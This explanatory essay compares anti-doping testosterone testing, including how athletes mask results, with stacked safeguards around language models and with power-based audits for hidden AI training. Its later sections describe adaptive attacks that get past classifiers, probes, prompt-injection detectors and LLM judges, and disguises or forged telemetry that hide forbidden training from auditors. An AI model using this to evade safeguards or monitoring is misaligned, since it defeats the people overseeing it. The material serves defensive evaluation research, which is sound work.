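Anti-doping laboratories have tested for testosterone since the early 1980s and have added several signals to look for, partly because athletes found ways to evade the earlier ones. Testosterone helps athletes build muscle and recover from training. It is difficult to test for because everyone's body makes it, and the testosterone in a drug has the same chemical structure. Finding it in urine therefore doesn't prove that an athlete doped.

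### The hormone ratio

The body also produces epitestosterone, which has the same atoms as testosterone in a slightly different arrangement and does not improve performance. Most adults excrete roughly equal amounts of the two. Taking testosterone raises the level of testosterone in the urine but not that of epitestosterone, so the ratio of testosterone to epitestosterone goes up. Suppose an athlete's urine contains 30 nanograms of each per millilitre, a ratio of 1. If the drug adds 210 nanograms of testosterone per millilitre, the ratio becomes 8. Drinking a lot of water dilutes both hormones equally, so the ratio stays at 8.

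In the early 1980s, the International Olympic Committee set a limit of 6 for the ratio of testosterone to epitestosterone (T/EpiT). *Presentation of the IRMS results of suspicious samples with elevated T/EpiT ratios* (Piper, Gougoulidis and colleagues, 2006) reports that healthy people usually have ratios between 0.3 and 3.3, but a few exceed 6 without taking anything. An athlete with a natural ratio of 1 could raise it fivefold and still pass, while someone with a natural ratio of 7 would wrongly appear to have doped.

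In 2004 the World Anti-Doping Agency lowered the limit to 4. This left dopers less room but more than doubled the number of samples that Piper's laboratory in Cologne had to examine with a slower test, which measures carbon isotopes. In 2005, only 34 of 603 suspicious samples (about 6%) from Cologne and other laboratories tested positive. Samples with ratios up to 10 showed no unusual isotope pattern as a group, so the lower limit may have caught few extra dopers that year.

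### Raising the other half of the ratio

An athlete can lower the ratio of testosterone to epitestosterone by raising the amount of epitestosterone. The best-documented case involves the Bay Area Laboratory Cooperative (BALCO), a Californian company that supplied banned drugs to athletes. One of its products, "the cream", contained both substances. Athletes used it alongside THG, a steroid that laboratories could not yet detect. The cream hid the drop in the body's own testosterone production that steroids like THG cause. The American Arbitration Association's *United States Anti-Doping Agency v. Michelle Collins* (2004), the award in a case against an American sprinter, explains that BALCO added the epitestosterone to keep the ratio within the limit.

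BALCO's president, Victor Conte, knew what the laboratories measured. In an email that the award quotes, he warned Collins not to use an ordinary testosterone gel because it would raise her ratio and cause a positive test, and he wrote that the cream would not.

The award lists 26 ratios from Collins's urine tests between 1999 and 2003. The highest was 5.23, so she passed every time. The three above 4 were all from 1999 and 2000. The panel considered doping proved only from early 2002, and her ratio never exceeded 2.3 from then on, so a limit of 4 would have made no difference in that period.

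A woman's ratio normally varies by up to 60%, but Collins's varied by more than 1,000% in 2003 alone. The panel suspended her for eight years based on these swings, blood tests that pointed to EPO, and her emails with Conte. Nothing she did to her urine could have changed the emails, which investigators obtained after searching BALCO's offices.

Masking took extra effort and money. BALCO had to obtain epitestosterone as well as testosterone, and BALCO and Collins repeatedly paid private laboratories to check her blood and urine. The panel thought she probably wanted to make sure her levels would not count as doping.

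Laboratories can also look for a masking agent. *In Vitro Androgen Bioassays as a Detection Method for Designer Androgens* lists an epitestosterone concentration above 200 nanograms per millilitre among the reasons for sending a sample to isotope testing. This threshold catches only heavy masking. Collins's highest recorded figure was 69.3, well below the threshold if her laboratories used the same unit.

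High epitestosterone is also weak evidence by itself. Aguilera, Hatton and Catlin (2002), in *Detection of epitestosterone doping by isotope ratio mass spectrometry*, examined samples from ten athletes with unusually high concentrations. One sample contained synthetic epitestosterone and probably synthetic testosterone, while the other nine looked natural.

Some athletes need no masking agent because of a genetic difference they may not know they have. The enzyme UGT2B17 attaches a sugar acid to testosterone, which allows the kidneys to excrete it in the form that laboratories measure. Many people, particularly in East Asia, have no copy of the gene for this enzyme. Much less testosterone reaches their urine, so their ratio of testosterone to epitestosterone can stay below 4 even after they take the drug.

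### Carbon isotopes

In the 1990s laboratories began to measure a second signal, the carbon isotopes in the hormones. About 1% of carbon atoms are carbon-13, which is slightly heavier than ordinary carbon-12. Soy, yams and wheat contain less carbon-13 than maize and sugar cane do (Strahm, Emery and colleagues, 2009, *Detection of testosterone administration based on the carbon isotope ratio profiling*). Manufacturers usually make testosterone from soy or Mexican yam. The body makes its own from cholesterol, whose carbon comes from a mixed diet, so natural testosterone usually contains more carbon-13.

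A laboratory burns each steroid to carbon dioxide and measures the two isotopes in the gas with a mass spectrometer. It reports the result in parts per thousand as

δ = (*R*(sample) ÷ *R*(standard) − 1) × 1,000,

where *R* is the amount of carbon-13 divided by the amount of carbon-12. Pharmaceutical testosterone usually measures −26 or lower, and the body's own steroids between about −17 and −25.

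A single threshold for everyone would work badly because diets differ. Strahm and colleagues tested 171 footballers in six countries. Androsterone, a breakdown product of testosterone, averaged −19.0 in South Africa and −22.0 in Italy. To control for diet, laboratories compare it with another steroid from the same athlete, such as pregnanediol, which the body does not make from testosterone. Under the World Anti-Doping Agency's 2004 rule, a difference of 3 or more indicates doping.

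Suppose an athlete's own steroids measure −22 and the drug measures −28. If a share *f* of the androsterone comes from the drug, the androsterone measures

−22 − 6*f*,

and the pregnanediol stays at −22. The difference reaches 3 when half of the androsterone comes from the drug.

Adding epitestosterone does not change this calculation, because the body makes neither androsterone nor pregnanediol from it. An evader could lower a hormone ratio of 8 to 1 and still have androsterone at −25 and pregnanediol at −22. Masking may leave another clue, because synthetic epitestosterone is also low in carbon-13. All four products that Aguilera and colleagues measured were at −30.3 or lower.

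The hormone ratio test and the isotope test use the same urine sample, so an athlete who swaps the sample defeats both. But the tests are independent against masking, because even an athlete who knows how both tests work cannot correct the isotopes by correcting the ratio.

#### Where the isotope test is weak

Comparing two steroids from the same athlete prevents diet from causing false alarms, but diet still affects how much doping the test can detect. If the drug measures −28, an athlete whose own steroids measure −18 reaches the limit when 30% of the androsterone comes from the drug, while an athlete at −24 reaches it at 75%.

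Piper and colleagues describe a sample from Stockholm with a high hormone ratio but only a small isotope difference in androsterone. The athlete's reference steroid was close to −25, so a drug at −27 could hardly have produced a difference of 3. The laboratory proved doping by measuring the isotopes of testosterone itself.

Strahm and colleagues argued that a limit of 3 was too generous for comparing androsterone with pregnanediol. In their six groups, the upper limit of normal differences was between 1.4 and 2.4. The athlete in the first example would exceed a limit of 2 when a third of the androsterone came from the drug, compared with half for a limit of 3. But for etiocholanolone, another breakdown product, normal differences could reach 3.4, so each pair of steroids needs its own limit.

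#### A second charge on the same sample

Having two tests helped the prosecution in the case against Floyd Landis. The American Arbitration Association's *United States Anti-Doping Agency and Floyd Landis* (2007) dismissed the charge based on his hormone ratio, because the French laboratory had checked one characteristic fragment of the molecule when the rules required three. It upheld the isotope charge on the same sample. The error affected only one test, but the same laboratory ran both, so more widespread carelessness there could have spoiled both results.

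### Testosterone that resembles the body's own

The isotope test assumes that the drug contains less carbon-13 than the athlete's own hormones. In 2006 Piper and colleagues warned that testosterone without this difference might come onto the market. *Carbon isotope ratio determination and investigation of seized testosterone preparations* (Forsdahl, Östreicher and colleagues, 2011) examined black-market products from Austria for ways around both existing tests, namely carbon isotopes close to the body's own and added epitestosterone. *Detection of Testosterone Esters in Urine* (Pecher, Forsdahl and colleagues, 2026) cites that study for the conclusion that some black-market products do not differ significantly from natural testosterone in their carbon isotopes.

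Testosterone products with carbon isotope ratios like those of natural testosterone seem to be rare. In *Investigations in carbon isotope ratios of seized testosterone and boldenone preparations*, Piper and Thevis (2021) measured 157 testosterone products that authorities had seized in Switzerland and Germany between 2013 and 2018. About 95% had ratios below −26, as expected. Six were between −25 and −26, and one, at −23.3, was indistinguishable from natural testosterone.

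The seven unusual products are harder to detect in some athletes than in others. An athlete whose own steroids measure −23, about average for northern Europe in the 2006 data, could take a product at −25.5 without ever reaching a difference of 3. In an athlete at −18, even the product at −23.3 would produce a difference of 3 once it made up 57% of the androsterone.

We don't know whether anyone made these products specifically to evade the test. A manufacturer could have used a different raw material for another reason. An athlete who buys testosterone at random is unlikely to get one of these products, and would need a specialised laboratory to tell. A supplier with access to such a laboratory could test a whole batch once and spread the cost over many customers.

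Taking isotope-matched testosterone still raises the hormone ratio, so it does not defeat the first test. But the isotope test that usually follows a high ratio finds nothing.

### The athlete's own history

Like the blood passport, the steroid profile compares an athlete's results with their own earlier ones. *Confounding factors and genetic polymorphism in the evaluation of individual steroid profiling* (Kuuranne, Saugy and Baume, 2014) describes how the profile tracks six steroids in urine, including testosterone and epitestosterone, and calculates individual limits for measures such as the ratio of those two. The ratio suits this method because it is fairly stable in any one person.

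Individual limits make masking harder. Collins's ratio could move between less than 0.2 and more than 5 without a positive test under a fixed limit of 6. With an individual limit, an evader has to keep the ratio close to its usual value through every change of dose, since a tester may arrive on any day. The profile should also help detect doping in people who lack the UGT2B17 gene. If someone's ratio is normally 0.1, a rise to 0.5 is suspicious even though it is far below 4.

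A change in the steroid profile can have causes other than doping. Alcohol can raise the ratio of testosterone to epitestosterone, and epitestosterone increases in early pregnancy. A change in the profile therefore leads to further tests, usually of isotopes. Piper, Geyer and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon isotope ratios of endogenous steroids found in human serum*, knew of no case in which the profile alone had led to a positive finding, although the rules allow it.

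### Blood and traces of the drug

The same 2021 paper describes two female athletes who had apparently taken testosterone. Their urine ratios did not rise, but the testosterone in their blood did. Trials in which women took low doses support the finding. Blood tests should also be useful for people without the UGT2B17 gene, who lack an enzyme that affects how testosterone leaves the body in urine.

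Higher testosterone in the blood does not by itself show where the hormone came from. Piper, Geyer and colleagues therefore developed an isotope test for blood serum and used samples from 65 athletes to estimate what differences are normal. The test needs about a millilitre of serum, so it requires a blood draw.

Testosterone esters are a more direct signal. Manufacturers make them by attaching a chemical group to testosterone so that an injection releases it slowly. The body does not make these esters, so finding one proves doping without a ratio, a baseline or an isotope comparison. Laboratories already look for esters in blood, including dried blood spots, but researchers had generally assumed that urine contained too little to detect.

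Pecher and colleagues showed otherwise in June 2026. They developed a method that can detect some esters at 0.05 trillionths of a gram per millilitre, and applied it to 13 urine samples in which isotope tests had already shown doping. They found esters in five samples, all of which had hormone ratios of at least 10.

The ester test thus missed eight of the 13 samples. Because the isotope test had already caught all 13, the experiment could not show how many more dopers the ester test would catch. But the two tests have different weaknesses. The isotope test is less reliable when the testosterone's isotope ratio is close to that of the body's own. The ester test would detect the same product if it contained an ester and enough of the ester reached the urine. Testosterone gels contain no ester, so the ester test cannot detect them, but ordinary gels still alter the isotope ratio.

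An evader who knows about the ester test can switch products, which limits his choice but need not cost much. Pecher and colleagues expect that dopers already favour gels and an oral form of testosterone because these are detectable for a shorter time. (The oral form does contain an ester.)

### What testing in sequence gives away

Laboratories now measure the steroids in every urine sample, compare the results with the athlete's individual limits, and send suspicious samples to isotope testing (Piper, Drewes and Thevis, 2026, *Supercritical Fluid Chromatography for Expedited Sample Clean‐Up in Isotope Ratio Mass Spectrometry*).

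They do this to save money and time. According to the Landis award, an isotope test costs as much as the entire first screening and takes two days. Chemists must first separate the steroids from the rest of the urine, which takes 45 to 90 minutes, and then spend up to an hour evaporating the liquid. The new method in the 2026 paper cuts the separation to 26 minutes and the evaporation to less than 10, though some steroids have to go through it twice.

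Suppose a laboratory screens 1,000 samples and flags 20 for isotope testing. At the prices in the Landis award, the total cost is the same as for 1,020 screenings. If the laboratory also tested the isotopes in every sample, the cost would be the same as for 2,000 screenings.

Running the isotope test only on samples that the hormone ratio flags saves resources but allows more evasion. Suppose that 100 samples come from dopers, that the ratio flags 60 of them, and that the isotope test detects 80% of the doped samples it is run on. Testing only the flagged samples catches 48 dopers, while testing all 100 would catch 80. If the dopers use a masking agent and the ratio flags only five samples, the laboratory catches four. The isotope test could still detect 80 if the laboratory ran it on every sample.

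The seven other samples that Landis gave during the 2006 Tour de France suggest that this loss is real. None had led to a charge, but when the French laboratory later tested their isotopes, it found evidence of synthetic testosterone in four of the seven. The laboratory had mixed in three samples from other sources so that the technicians would not know whose they were testing. Landis disputed the laboratory's methods, and seven samples from one rider are too few to show how often this happens.

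For athletes who do not mask, the loss is probably smaller than in the example, because the two tests tend to miss the same samples. Both signals grow with the dose. In the 2005 data from Cologne, positive samples with higher hormone ratios also tended to have larger isotope differences. The isotope test may therefore also miss a dose too small for the ratio test to detect.

Cost is a stronger reason for testing in sequence than fear of false accusations. For the pair of steroids that the Cologne laboratory used, a limit of 2.8 was four standard deviations from the average of the samples it judged negative. If the values follow a bell curve, about three clean samples in 100,000 would exceed that limit.

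The sequence also protects users of isotope-matched testosterone. The first test may flag them, but the isotope test does not confirm the result. Adding the isotope test made convictions more reliable and cleared people with naturally high ratios, but since a case normally needs positive results on both tests, an evader has to defeat only one.

Testers can skip the first step and go straight to isotope tests. The Court of Arbitration for Sport's *CAS 2007/A/1348 IAAF vs BUL & Vania Stambolova & Venelina Veneva* (2008) records that the international athletics federation ordered these tests directly on three samples, and that all three indicated synthetic testosterone or a related substance. BoxingScene's *USADA* reports Conte's later argument that the US Anti-Doping Agency might have missed a boxer whom another organisation had caught, because it did not run isotope tests on every sample.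 The agency said it had run them on all samples from the fight between Floyd Mayweather and Miguel Cotto.

A cheaper option is to run isotope tests on a random 5% of the samples that pass the first screen. In the example with 1,000 samples, this would add 49 tests and raise the total cost by about 5%. If the isotope test detects 80% of doped samples, an athlete who masks successfully and gives ten doped samples a year would have a 34% chance of being caught at least once. Random isotope tests would not help against isotope-matched testosterone. To detect that, the laboratory would have to look for esters or some other signal.

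## Whether stacked safeguards around a language model fail independently

An athlete whose hormone ratio looks normal usually isn't given the isotope test, so beating the ratio test is usually enough. Developers who put several safeguards around a language model can instead let any one of them block a request, so someone who wants help with a forbidden task has to get past them all. How much harder that is than getting past one depends on whether the safeguards make different mistakes.

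### Why developers combine safeguards

A developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests, filter requests before the model sees them, have a second model judge requests and answers, or read the model's internal activity. None of these is reliable by itself. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the company's safety mechanisms as individually imperfect but very hard to get past in combination, an approach called "defense in depth". *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) reports that OpenAI also lists defense in depth as a core principle, and compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident happens only if the holes line up.

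Some evidence suggests that different kinds of safeguard make different mistakes. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared two classifiers with a probe, a simple program that reads the protected model's internal activity. The probe adds almost no computation because the model already produces that activity. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from human testers, the probe's scores correlated less with the larger classifier's scores than the smaller classifier's did. Combining the probe with the larger classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers.

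Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, found a similar difference in safeguards for AI agents, which can delete files or send data. The study tested four language models acting as judges, and a set of 174 fixed text rules, on 560 proposed actions that should have been blocked. Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. Both missed the same 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. The rules missed 13.4%, and 1.3% got past both the rules and one of those judges, about what independent errors would give.

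Yang converts such results into a number of independent layers,

*n* = ln *P* ÷ ln *g*,

where *P* is the share of actions that every layer misses and *g* is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates. For the two judges, *n* is ln 0.052 ÷ ln 0.105, or about 1.3. When Yang counted a referral to a human reviewer as a miss, pairs of judges were worth 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and the rules with one judge were worth 1.9 to 2.1. Using judges from different companies did not clearly help. Larger panels have the same problem: ten judges provided about 3.5 judges' worth of independent evidence in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), and nine provided about two in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026).

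The rules, though, missed 53% of dangerous actions in a collection on topics they had not been written for. Adding more rules cut the rules' misses by a fifth overall but caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. On dangerous code collected by another team, the rules and a judge were only about halfway between complete dependence and independence. Yang therefore does not claim to have established independence. Nobody in the experiment was trying to get past the safeguards, and an informed evader could read the rules.

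### Seven safeguards and three questions

In an August 2026 study, Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards against an attacker that knew how each one worked. They used an automated attack to seek harmful answers to 100 harmful requests from two older open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b-chat. A separate language model judged whether the attack had succeeded on each request. They ran the attack three times because it involves chance.

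One safeguard, a likelihood filter, flags wording to which the protected model assigns low probability. Another flags odd-looking text without using a model. Two probes read the model's internal activity, one at an early stage and one in the middle. A refusal prompt adds instructions that make the model more likely to refuse. A voting safeguard gives the model several slightly altered copies of the request and follows the majority of its responses. The last safeguard, a guard classifier, is a separate model with 8 billion parameters that checks both the request and the answer.

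Alotaibi and Ahmed asked three questions that people often treat as one:

- Are the same requests vulnerable when the attacker can adapt to each safeguard separately?
- Do two safeguards fail on the same input?
- What gets through when the attacker targets the assembled stack?

Different versions of a request may get past each of two safeguards even if no single version gets past both. For example, a honey producer might beat the instrument with one recipe and the pollen count with another, though neither recipe passes both tests. The formula for joint misses depends on whether the same input gets past both safeguards, but an experiment that attacks each safeguard separately shows only whether the request is vulnerable at each one. Neither result determines what the assembled stack will let through, because one safeguard can change what the next one receives.

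The table gives each safeguard's results when used alone on Vicuna. The last column is the share of 100 harmless requests that went unanswered.

| Safeguard | First attack succeeded | Second attack succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Likelihood filter | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Odd-text filter | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Early probe | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Middle probe | 73% | 21% | 26% |
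| Refusal prompt | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Voting safeguard | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Guard classifier | 3% | 19% | 26% |

Five of the seven safeguards made no clear difference against the first attack. The voting safeguard helped a little, and the guard classifier stopped most attempts.

### The same requests get through

A correlation between the failures of two safeguards is hard to interpret without a control. Suppose an attack always succeeds on 70 of 100 requests and always fails on the other 30. Two safeguards that do nothing will let through the same 70 requests, so their failures will have a correlation of 1 even if the safeguards work in different ways.

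As a control, Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the unprotected model three times and compared which requests succeeded each time. The correlations between pairs of runs were 0.66, 0.64 and 0.56, an average of 0.62.

Among the 15 pairs of safeguards that exclude the guard classifier, none clearly failed together more than two attacks on an unprotected model succeeded together. The pairs' correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, and the highest was only 0.026 above the control's average, well within the variation between the control runs. Without the control, these correlations would suggest that the safeguards share weaknesses.

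Much of the correlation arose because some requests were easier than others. When Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how often each request succeeded against the unprotected model, the average correlation for the 15 pairs fell 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. Similarly, the two honey tests had correlated errors because both struggled with the rare syrup.

The six pairs that include the guard classifier had correlations between 0.01 and 0.11. The classifier let so little through that there were hardly any failures to compare, so these low correlations don't show that it complements the other safeguards well. For the same reason, this method is least informative about the most effective safeguards.

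Automated grading does not seem to explain the result. One of the researchers labelled 618 responses without seeing the automated grades. With those labels, the control's average was 0.59, and none of the 15 pairs was above it.

#### Two safeguards and one input

To see whether safeguards fail on the same inputs, Alotaibi and Ahmed collected 800 prompts from attacks on the seven safeguards and the unprotected model, then gave all 800 to every safeguard. The likelihood filter and the early probe blocked none of them, so each had a correlation of exactly 1 with the other and with the unprotected model. The correlation between the two safeguards is therefore not evidence that they share particular blind spots.

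The odd-text filter blocked only 7 of the 800, and the middle probe only 30. Four of the seven safeguards therefore blocked very little, and the correlations among them mostly reflect that. These figures come from one run, without the repeated control used in the comparison of requests.

### What the assembled stack let through

With all seven safeguards in place, the first attack succeeded in 7 of 300 attempts, or 2.3%. The guard classifier alone had let through 9. These numbers are too small to show whether the other six safeguards added anything.

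Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore removed the classifier and attacked the remaining six safeguards together. The attack succeeded 57% of the time, compared with 65% against the strongest of the six alone, so adding the other five reduced its success by about 7 percentage points. They also tested four pairs, and none blocked more attacks than its stronger member did alone.

When the six safeguards were tested separately, the attack beat all six on 47% of requests. Against the assembled stack it succeeded on 57%, so a developer who had run only the separate tests would have overestimated the stack's protection. For the pairs, the gap was 7 to 9 points. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute these gaps to interactions between the safeguards.

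However, random variation between runs could explain much of the gap between predicted and actual success. If two runs each succeed on 74% of requests and have a correlation of 0.62, both succeed on about 67%. Separate tests of two useless safeguards would therefore predict 67%, while an attack on the pair would succeed 74% of the time. Alotaibi and Ahmed found gaps similar to this 7-point difference for their pairs. Random variation can lower the prediction further when it requires success in six separate runs. Whatever the cause, the separate tests made the stack look stronger than it was.

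On Llama-2, the first attack succeeded against the unprotected model only about 15% of the time, which made the correlations too unstable to interpret. The stack without the guard classifier again did worse than expected from testing its safeguards separately, letting through 6.3% of attacks instead of 1.3%. Its strongest safeguard alone had let through 5.3%.

#### A different attack

How well the guard classifier worked depended on the attack. The first automated attack succeeded against it 3% of the time, trying 720 candidates per request. A second, which worked differently, succeeded 19% of the time, although it typically tried only 24. The classifier made little difference to this second attack, which succeeded 22% of the time with no safeguard.

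The two attacks also exploited different weaknesses in the classifier. Of the 64 attempts that got past it under at least one attack, 55 succeeded only under the second, 6 only under the first, and 3 under both. A developer who had run only the first attack would have concluded that the classifier alone was almost sufficient.

The result about pairs did hold for the second attack. The control's average correlation was lower, at 0.30, and the highest pair's correlation was just 0.03 above that average.

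### The cost in harmless requests

As with the honey tests, adding safeguards adds false alarms. The increase is smaller when the safeguards make the same mistakes, because two safeguards that refuse the same harmless request inconvenience the user only once.

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards separately on Vicuna with 100 harmless requests, and 60 were refused by at least one safeguard. If the safeguards had erred independently, about 81 would have been refused, so their mistakes overlapped. But when stacked, the safeguards refused 83, including 23 that none had refused alone. On another set of 400 harmless requests, the stack refused 398.

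Interaction between the safeguards is a much better explanation here than it was for the attacks, because nobody was searching for inputs that might succeed by luck. The refusal prompt and the voting safeguard both change the model's input, and the probes read the internal activity that results, so one safeguard can react to a change made by another.

Stacked safeguards do not have to refuse this many requests. Cunningham and colleagues report that their system flagged only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, though most ordinary requests look less suspicious than those in Alotaibi and Ahmed's sets. With Fable 5, Anthropic accepted more refusals of harmless requests to miss fewer harmful ones.

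### One model behind every safeguard

Alotaibi and Ahmed call the protected model a substrate that all seven safeguards share, and they had expected it to be a common cause of failure. An input that stops the model from refusing might also mislead a filter that uses the model's probabilities or a probe that reads its internal activity.

The middle probe blocked 89 of the 100 harmful requests in their original form but none of the versions produced by the first attack on Vicuna. The probe reads the model's internal activity, which the attacker could still alter because it depends on the input.

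Some safeguards depend on the model more than others. The guard classifier, which reads text, blocked 96% of the first attack's prompts on both models. The middle probe blocked none on Vicuna and about half on Llama-2. Nearly all the requests it blocked on Llama-2 had also failed against that model without a safeguard, so the probe added little protection.

The experiment does not settle whether sharing a model makes safeguards fail together. The safeguards tended to let through the same requests, so their failures were clearly not statistically independent. The difficulty of the requests explains much of that, but the rest could come from the benchmark, the grading or a weakness the safeguards share. A shared weakness could still have a moderate effect even though no pair was clearly above 0.62, because the uncertainty range for a typical pair was 0.34 wide.

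A better test would put the same safeguards around several models and see whether the safeguards' failures become more or less correlated. It would need models that the attack succeeds against only some of the time, because correlation can't be measured for a safeguard that always succeeds or always fails.

All seven safeguards also depend on the same request, which the attacker writes. Some check its text and others check what the model does with it, so one change to the wording can affect every signal. Similarly, the pulse and the visual flaws in the fake videos were both in the pixels that the forger's software produced.

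### Twenty inputs aimed at one detector

The prompt-shield project, an open-source collection of detectors for prompt injection, has tried to find signals that an attacker must evade separately. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) reports several small trials of these detectors. One detector compares text with known attack phrases and allows for synonyms. It caught 19 of 20 ordinary attacks but none of 20 written by someone who knew its word list. Another looks for sudden changes in writing style. It caught 20 out of 20 attacks, but none when the attacker knew its limits.

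Munirathinam then gave the 20 inputs that had evaded the style detector to the full collection of 34 detectors, which blocked all 20. A general AI classifier in the collection detected every one. With that classifier switched off, the other detectors still blocked 14.

The trial shows that evading the style detector did not automatically defeat the others. It doesn't show how hard it is to evade all of them together, because nobody had designed the inputs to get past the classifier or the detector for known phrases. A test of the whole stack needs an attacker who can see or anticipate its combined result and who keeps adapting until an input passes or the attacker gives up.

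The samples are also small, so even for inputs of this kind, 20 detections out of 20 are compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 14%. In another trial, Munirathinam hid instructions in 30 business documents, matching the tone of the surrounding text. With the AI classifier switched off, the collection caught 22 of the 30 and wrongly flagged 2 of 20 harmless documents. The style detector caught none of the 30, although it had scored perfectly on an earlier set made with knowledge of what it measures.

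Munirathinam acknowledges that the trials were preliminary and plans a larger trial that adapts to each of five layers in turn, with 100 pairs of inputs for each test. That trial would still not show whether one input can pass all five layers.

### People attacking a complete system

Cunningham and colleagues had human testers attack an assembled system. The testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts to make a protected model answer eight dangerous questions. They found one serious weakness, but no method that obtained detailed answers to all eight. Earlier, 695,000 attempts on an older system with two classifiers had revealed 13 serious weaknesses.

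At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have revealed about four weaknesses, with roughly a one in eight chance of finding at most one. The comparison therefore favours the new system but isn't conclusive. The classifier also changed between the two systems, so we can't tell how much of any improvement came from adding the probe.

The new system saves money by running the probe on every exchange and the classifier only on the roughly 5.5% that the probe flags. The developers can set a low threshold for flagging, because a false alarm at that stage only uses extra computing time. But as in testosterone testing, an attacker who can keep the first score below the threshold never faces the second test.

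## Reading computers through power use and network traffic

All the safeguards around a language model depend on a request that the attacker writes. An auditor who wants to know what a data centre is computing can instead measure its electricity use, which is a different kind of evidence from the operator's reports. Governments that agreed to limit the training of powerful AI models would need such a check, because an operator who trained a forbidden model would be unlikely to report it.

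### Why training and running a model use power differently

Running a model takes a forward pass, which turns an input into an output. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how the model's parameters should change, and an update, which changes them. According to Rahman and Tajdari's *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Training on a text therefore uses about three times as much energy as running the model on it. During the update, the chip mostly waits for memory, so it draws less current.

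Large training runs also use power in a regular cycle, because thousands of chips compute together, pause to exchange results and start again about once a second. According to *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a new power supply for such chips, a job on 50,000 of them might draw 35 megawatts while computing and 7 during the exchange. Users' requests to a finished model arrive irregularly, so the power used to answer them varies without a regular cycle. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes this variation as random.

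*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) points out that the energy needed for each operation depends on the chip, its firmware and its cooling, so the same total energy use could cover quite different amounts of work. For an auditor, the pattern of power use over time is more useful than the total.

### A probe on one chip

In September 2026, Gargiulo and Kulp tested how much an outside observer can learn from a single Nvidia H200, a chip for AI data centres (*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*). They clamped a probe around its power cables and recorded the current ten million times a second for five seconds at a time.

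Of the 930 recordings of undisguised work, 680 covered 17 open models with 4 to 21 billion parameters. Each model was recorded ten times running normally and ten times in each of three kinds of training. The other 250 recordings covered 25 non-AI conditions, such as sorting numbers or sitting idle. A classifier first decided whether a recording showed AI work and then whether that work was training. It used 30 features of the signal, none of which depended on the absolute strength of the current.

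The classifier correctly labeled 97% of recordings as training, running a model, or non-AI work, even though the models in those recordings were not in its training data. Labeling every recording as training would have been correct 55% of the time. However, the recordings of models running normally covered only the processing of input text, not the word-by-word generation of a chatbot's answer.

Gargiulo and Kulp then made 680 recordings of training under four disguises meant to make it look like normal running. The table shows how much of the training each version of the detector caught. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals that allow for differences between the 17 models.

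| Training | Detector had seen no disguises | Detector had seen the other three disguises | Detector had seen all four, but not this model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisguised | 94–100% | 100% | 100% |
| Disguise A | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Disguise B | 74–92% | 100% | 100% |
| Disguise C | 80–100% | 99–100% | 100% |
| Disguise D | 30–74% | 48–88% | 86–100% |
| Disguise D, with an added rule | 90–100% | 98–100% | 100% |

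The middle column is the most relevant to a new evasion because it shows how well the detector works on a disguise that is new to it. A new model reduced the detector's performance much less than a new disguise did.

The disguises cut training speed by 28% to 69% in the four models for which Gargiulo and Kulp give figures, so training that normally takes a month would take 1.4 to 3.3 months. Disguise D also restricted how much of the model training could change.

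#### The added rule

Under disguise D, the update took up only about 1% of each recording. The classifier's features describe the whole five seconds, so they barely registered it. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore added a rule that looks for the brief dip in current during an update. It measures

depth = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average ÷ median).

A signal with a median strength of 100 that falls to 32 at its lowest has a depth of 0.68, which was typical for disguise D. The rule relabels a recording as training if the depth exceeds a threshold, which was 0.32 for the detector in the middle column. An idle chip draws little current too, so the rule also requires most of the signal's power during the dip to be at low frequencies, as it is during an update.

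Gargiulo and Kulp chose the lowest threshold at which the rule relabelled none of their honest recordings. This choice guaranteed that the rule added no false alarms on those recordings. When they chose the threshold using some of the recordings and tested it on the rest, the rule raised the false alarm rate by 2.5 percentage points for the detector in the middle column and by 0.6 and 1.4 points for the other two.

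A day contains 17,280 five-second windows, so 2.5% would mean 432 extra false alarms per chip each day. An auditor could wait for repeated flags, but this would not help if the same honest program set off the rule every time.

Nobody in the study tried to defeat the rule after learning how it worked, so the 98% may not hold for informed evaders.

### Readings that the operator can forge

AI chips already report their own power use, temperature and memory use, and collecting these readings takes almost no extra resources. Rahman and Tajdari used nine kinds of these readings, taken once a second, from 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia chip models. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy.

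Rahman and Tajdari then alternated between inventing disguises and retraining the classifier for five rounds. In the last round, the evader had a full copy of the previous round's classifier and avoided detection up to 94% of the time. They then retrained the classifier on some of these disguises and tested it on two groups of other disguises of the same general kind. It detected 43% of one group and 87% of the other. Those disguises were designed to evade the older version, so an evader with a copy of the new one could presumably avoid detection more often. Rahman and Tajdari leave open whether someone who has the classifier can always evade it.

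An operator who controls the machine can send the auditor old readings from a permitted job while a forbidden one runs, so he may not need to disguise the forbidden job. Gargiulo and Kulp note that improving the classifier cannot expose this, because the readings it receives do come from a permitted job. Rahman and Tajdari assume that tamper-resistant hardware protects the readings on their way to the auditor. Manifund's *adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, a funding proposal for follow-up work, acknowledges that an evader could forge the readings and proposes using external sensors.

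#### Who has custody of a channel

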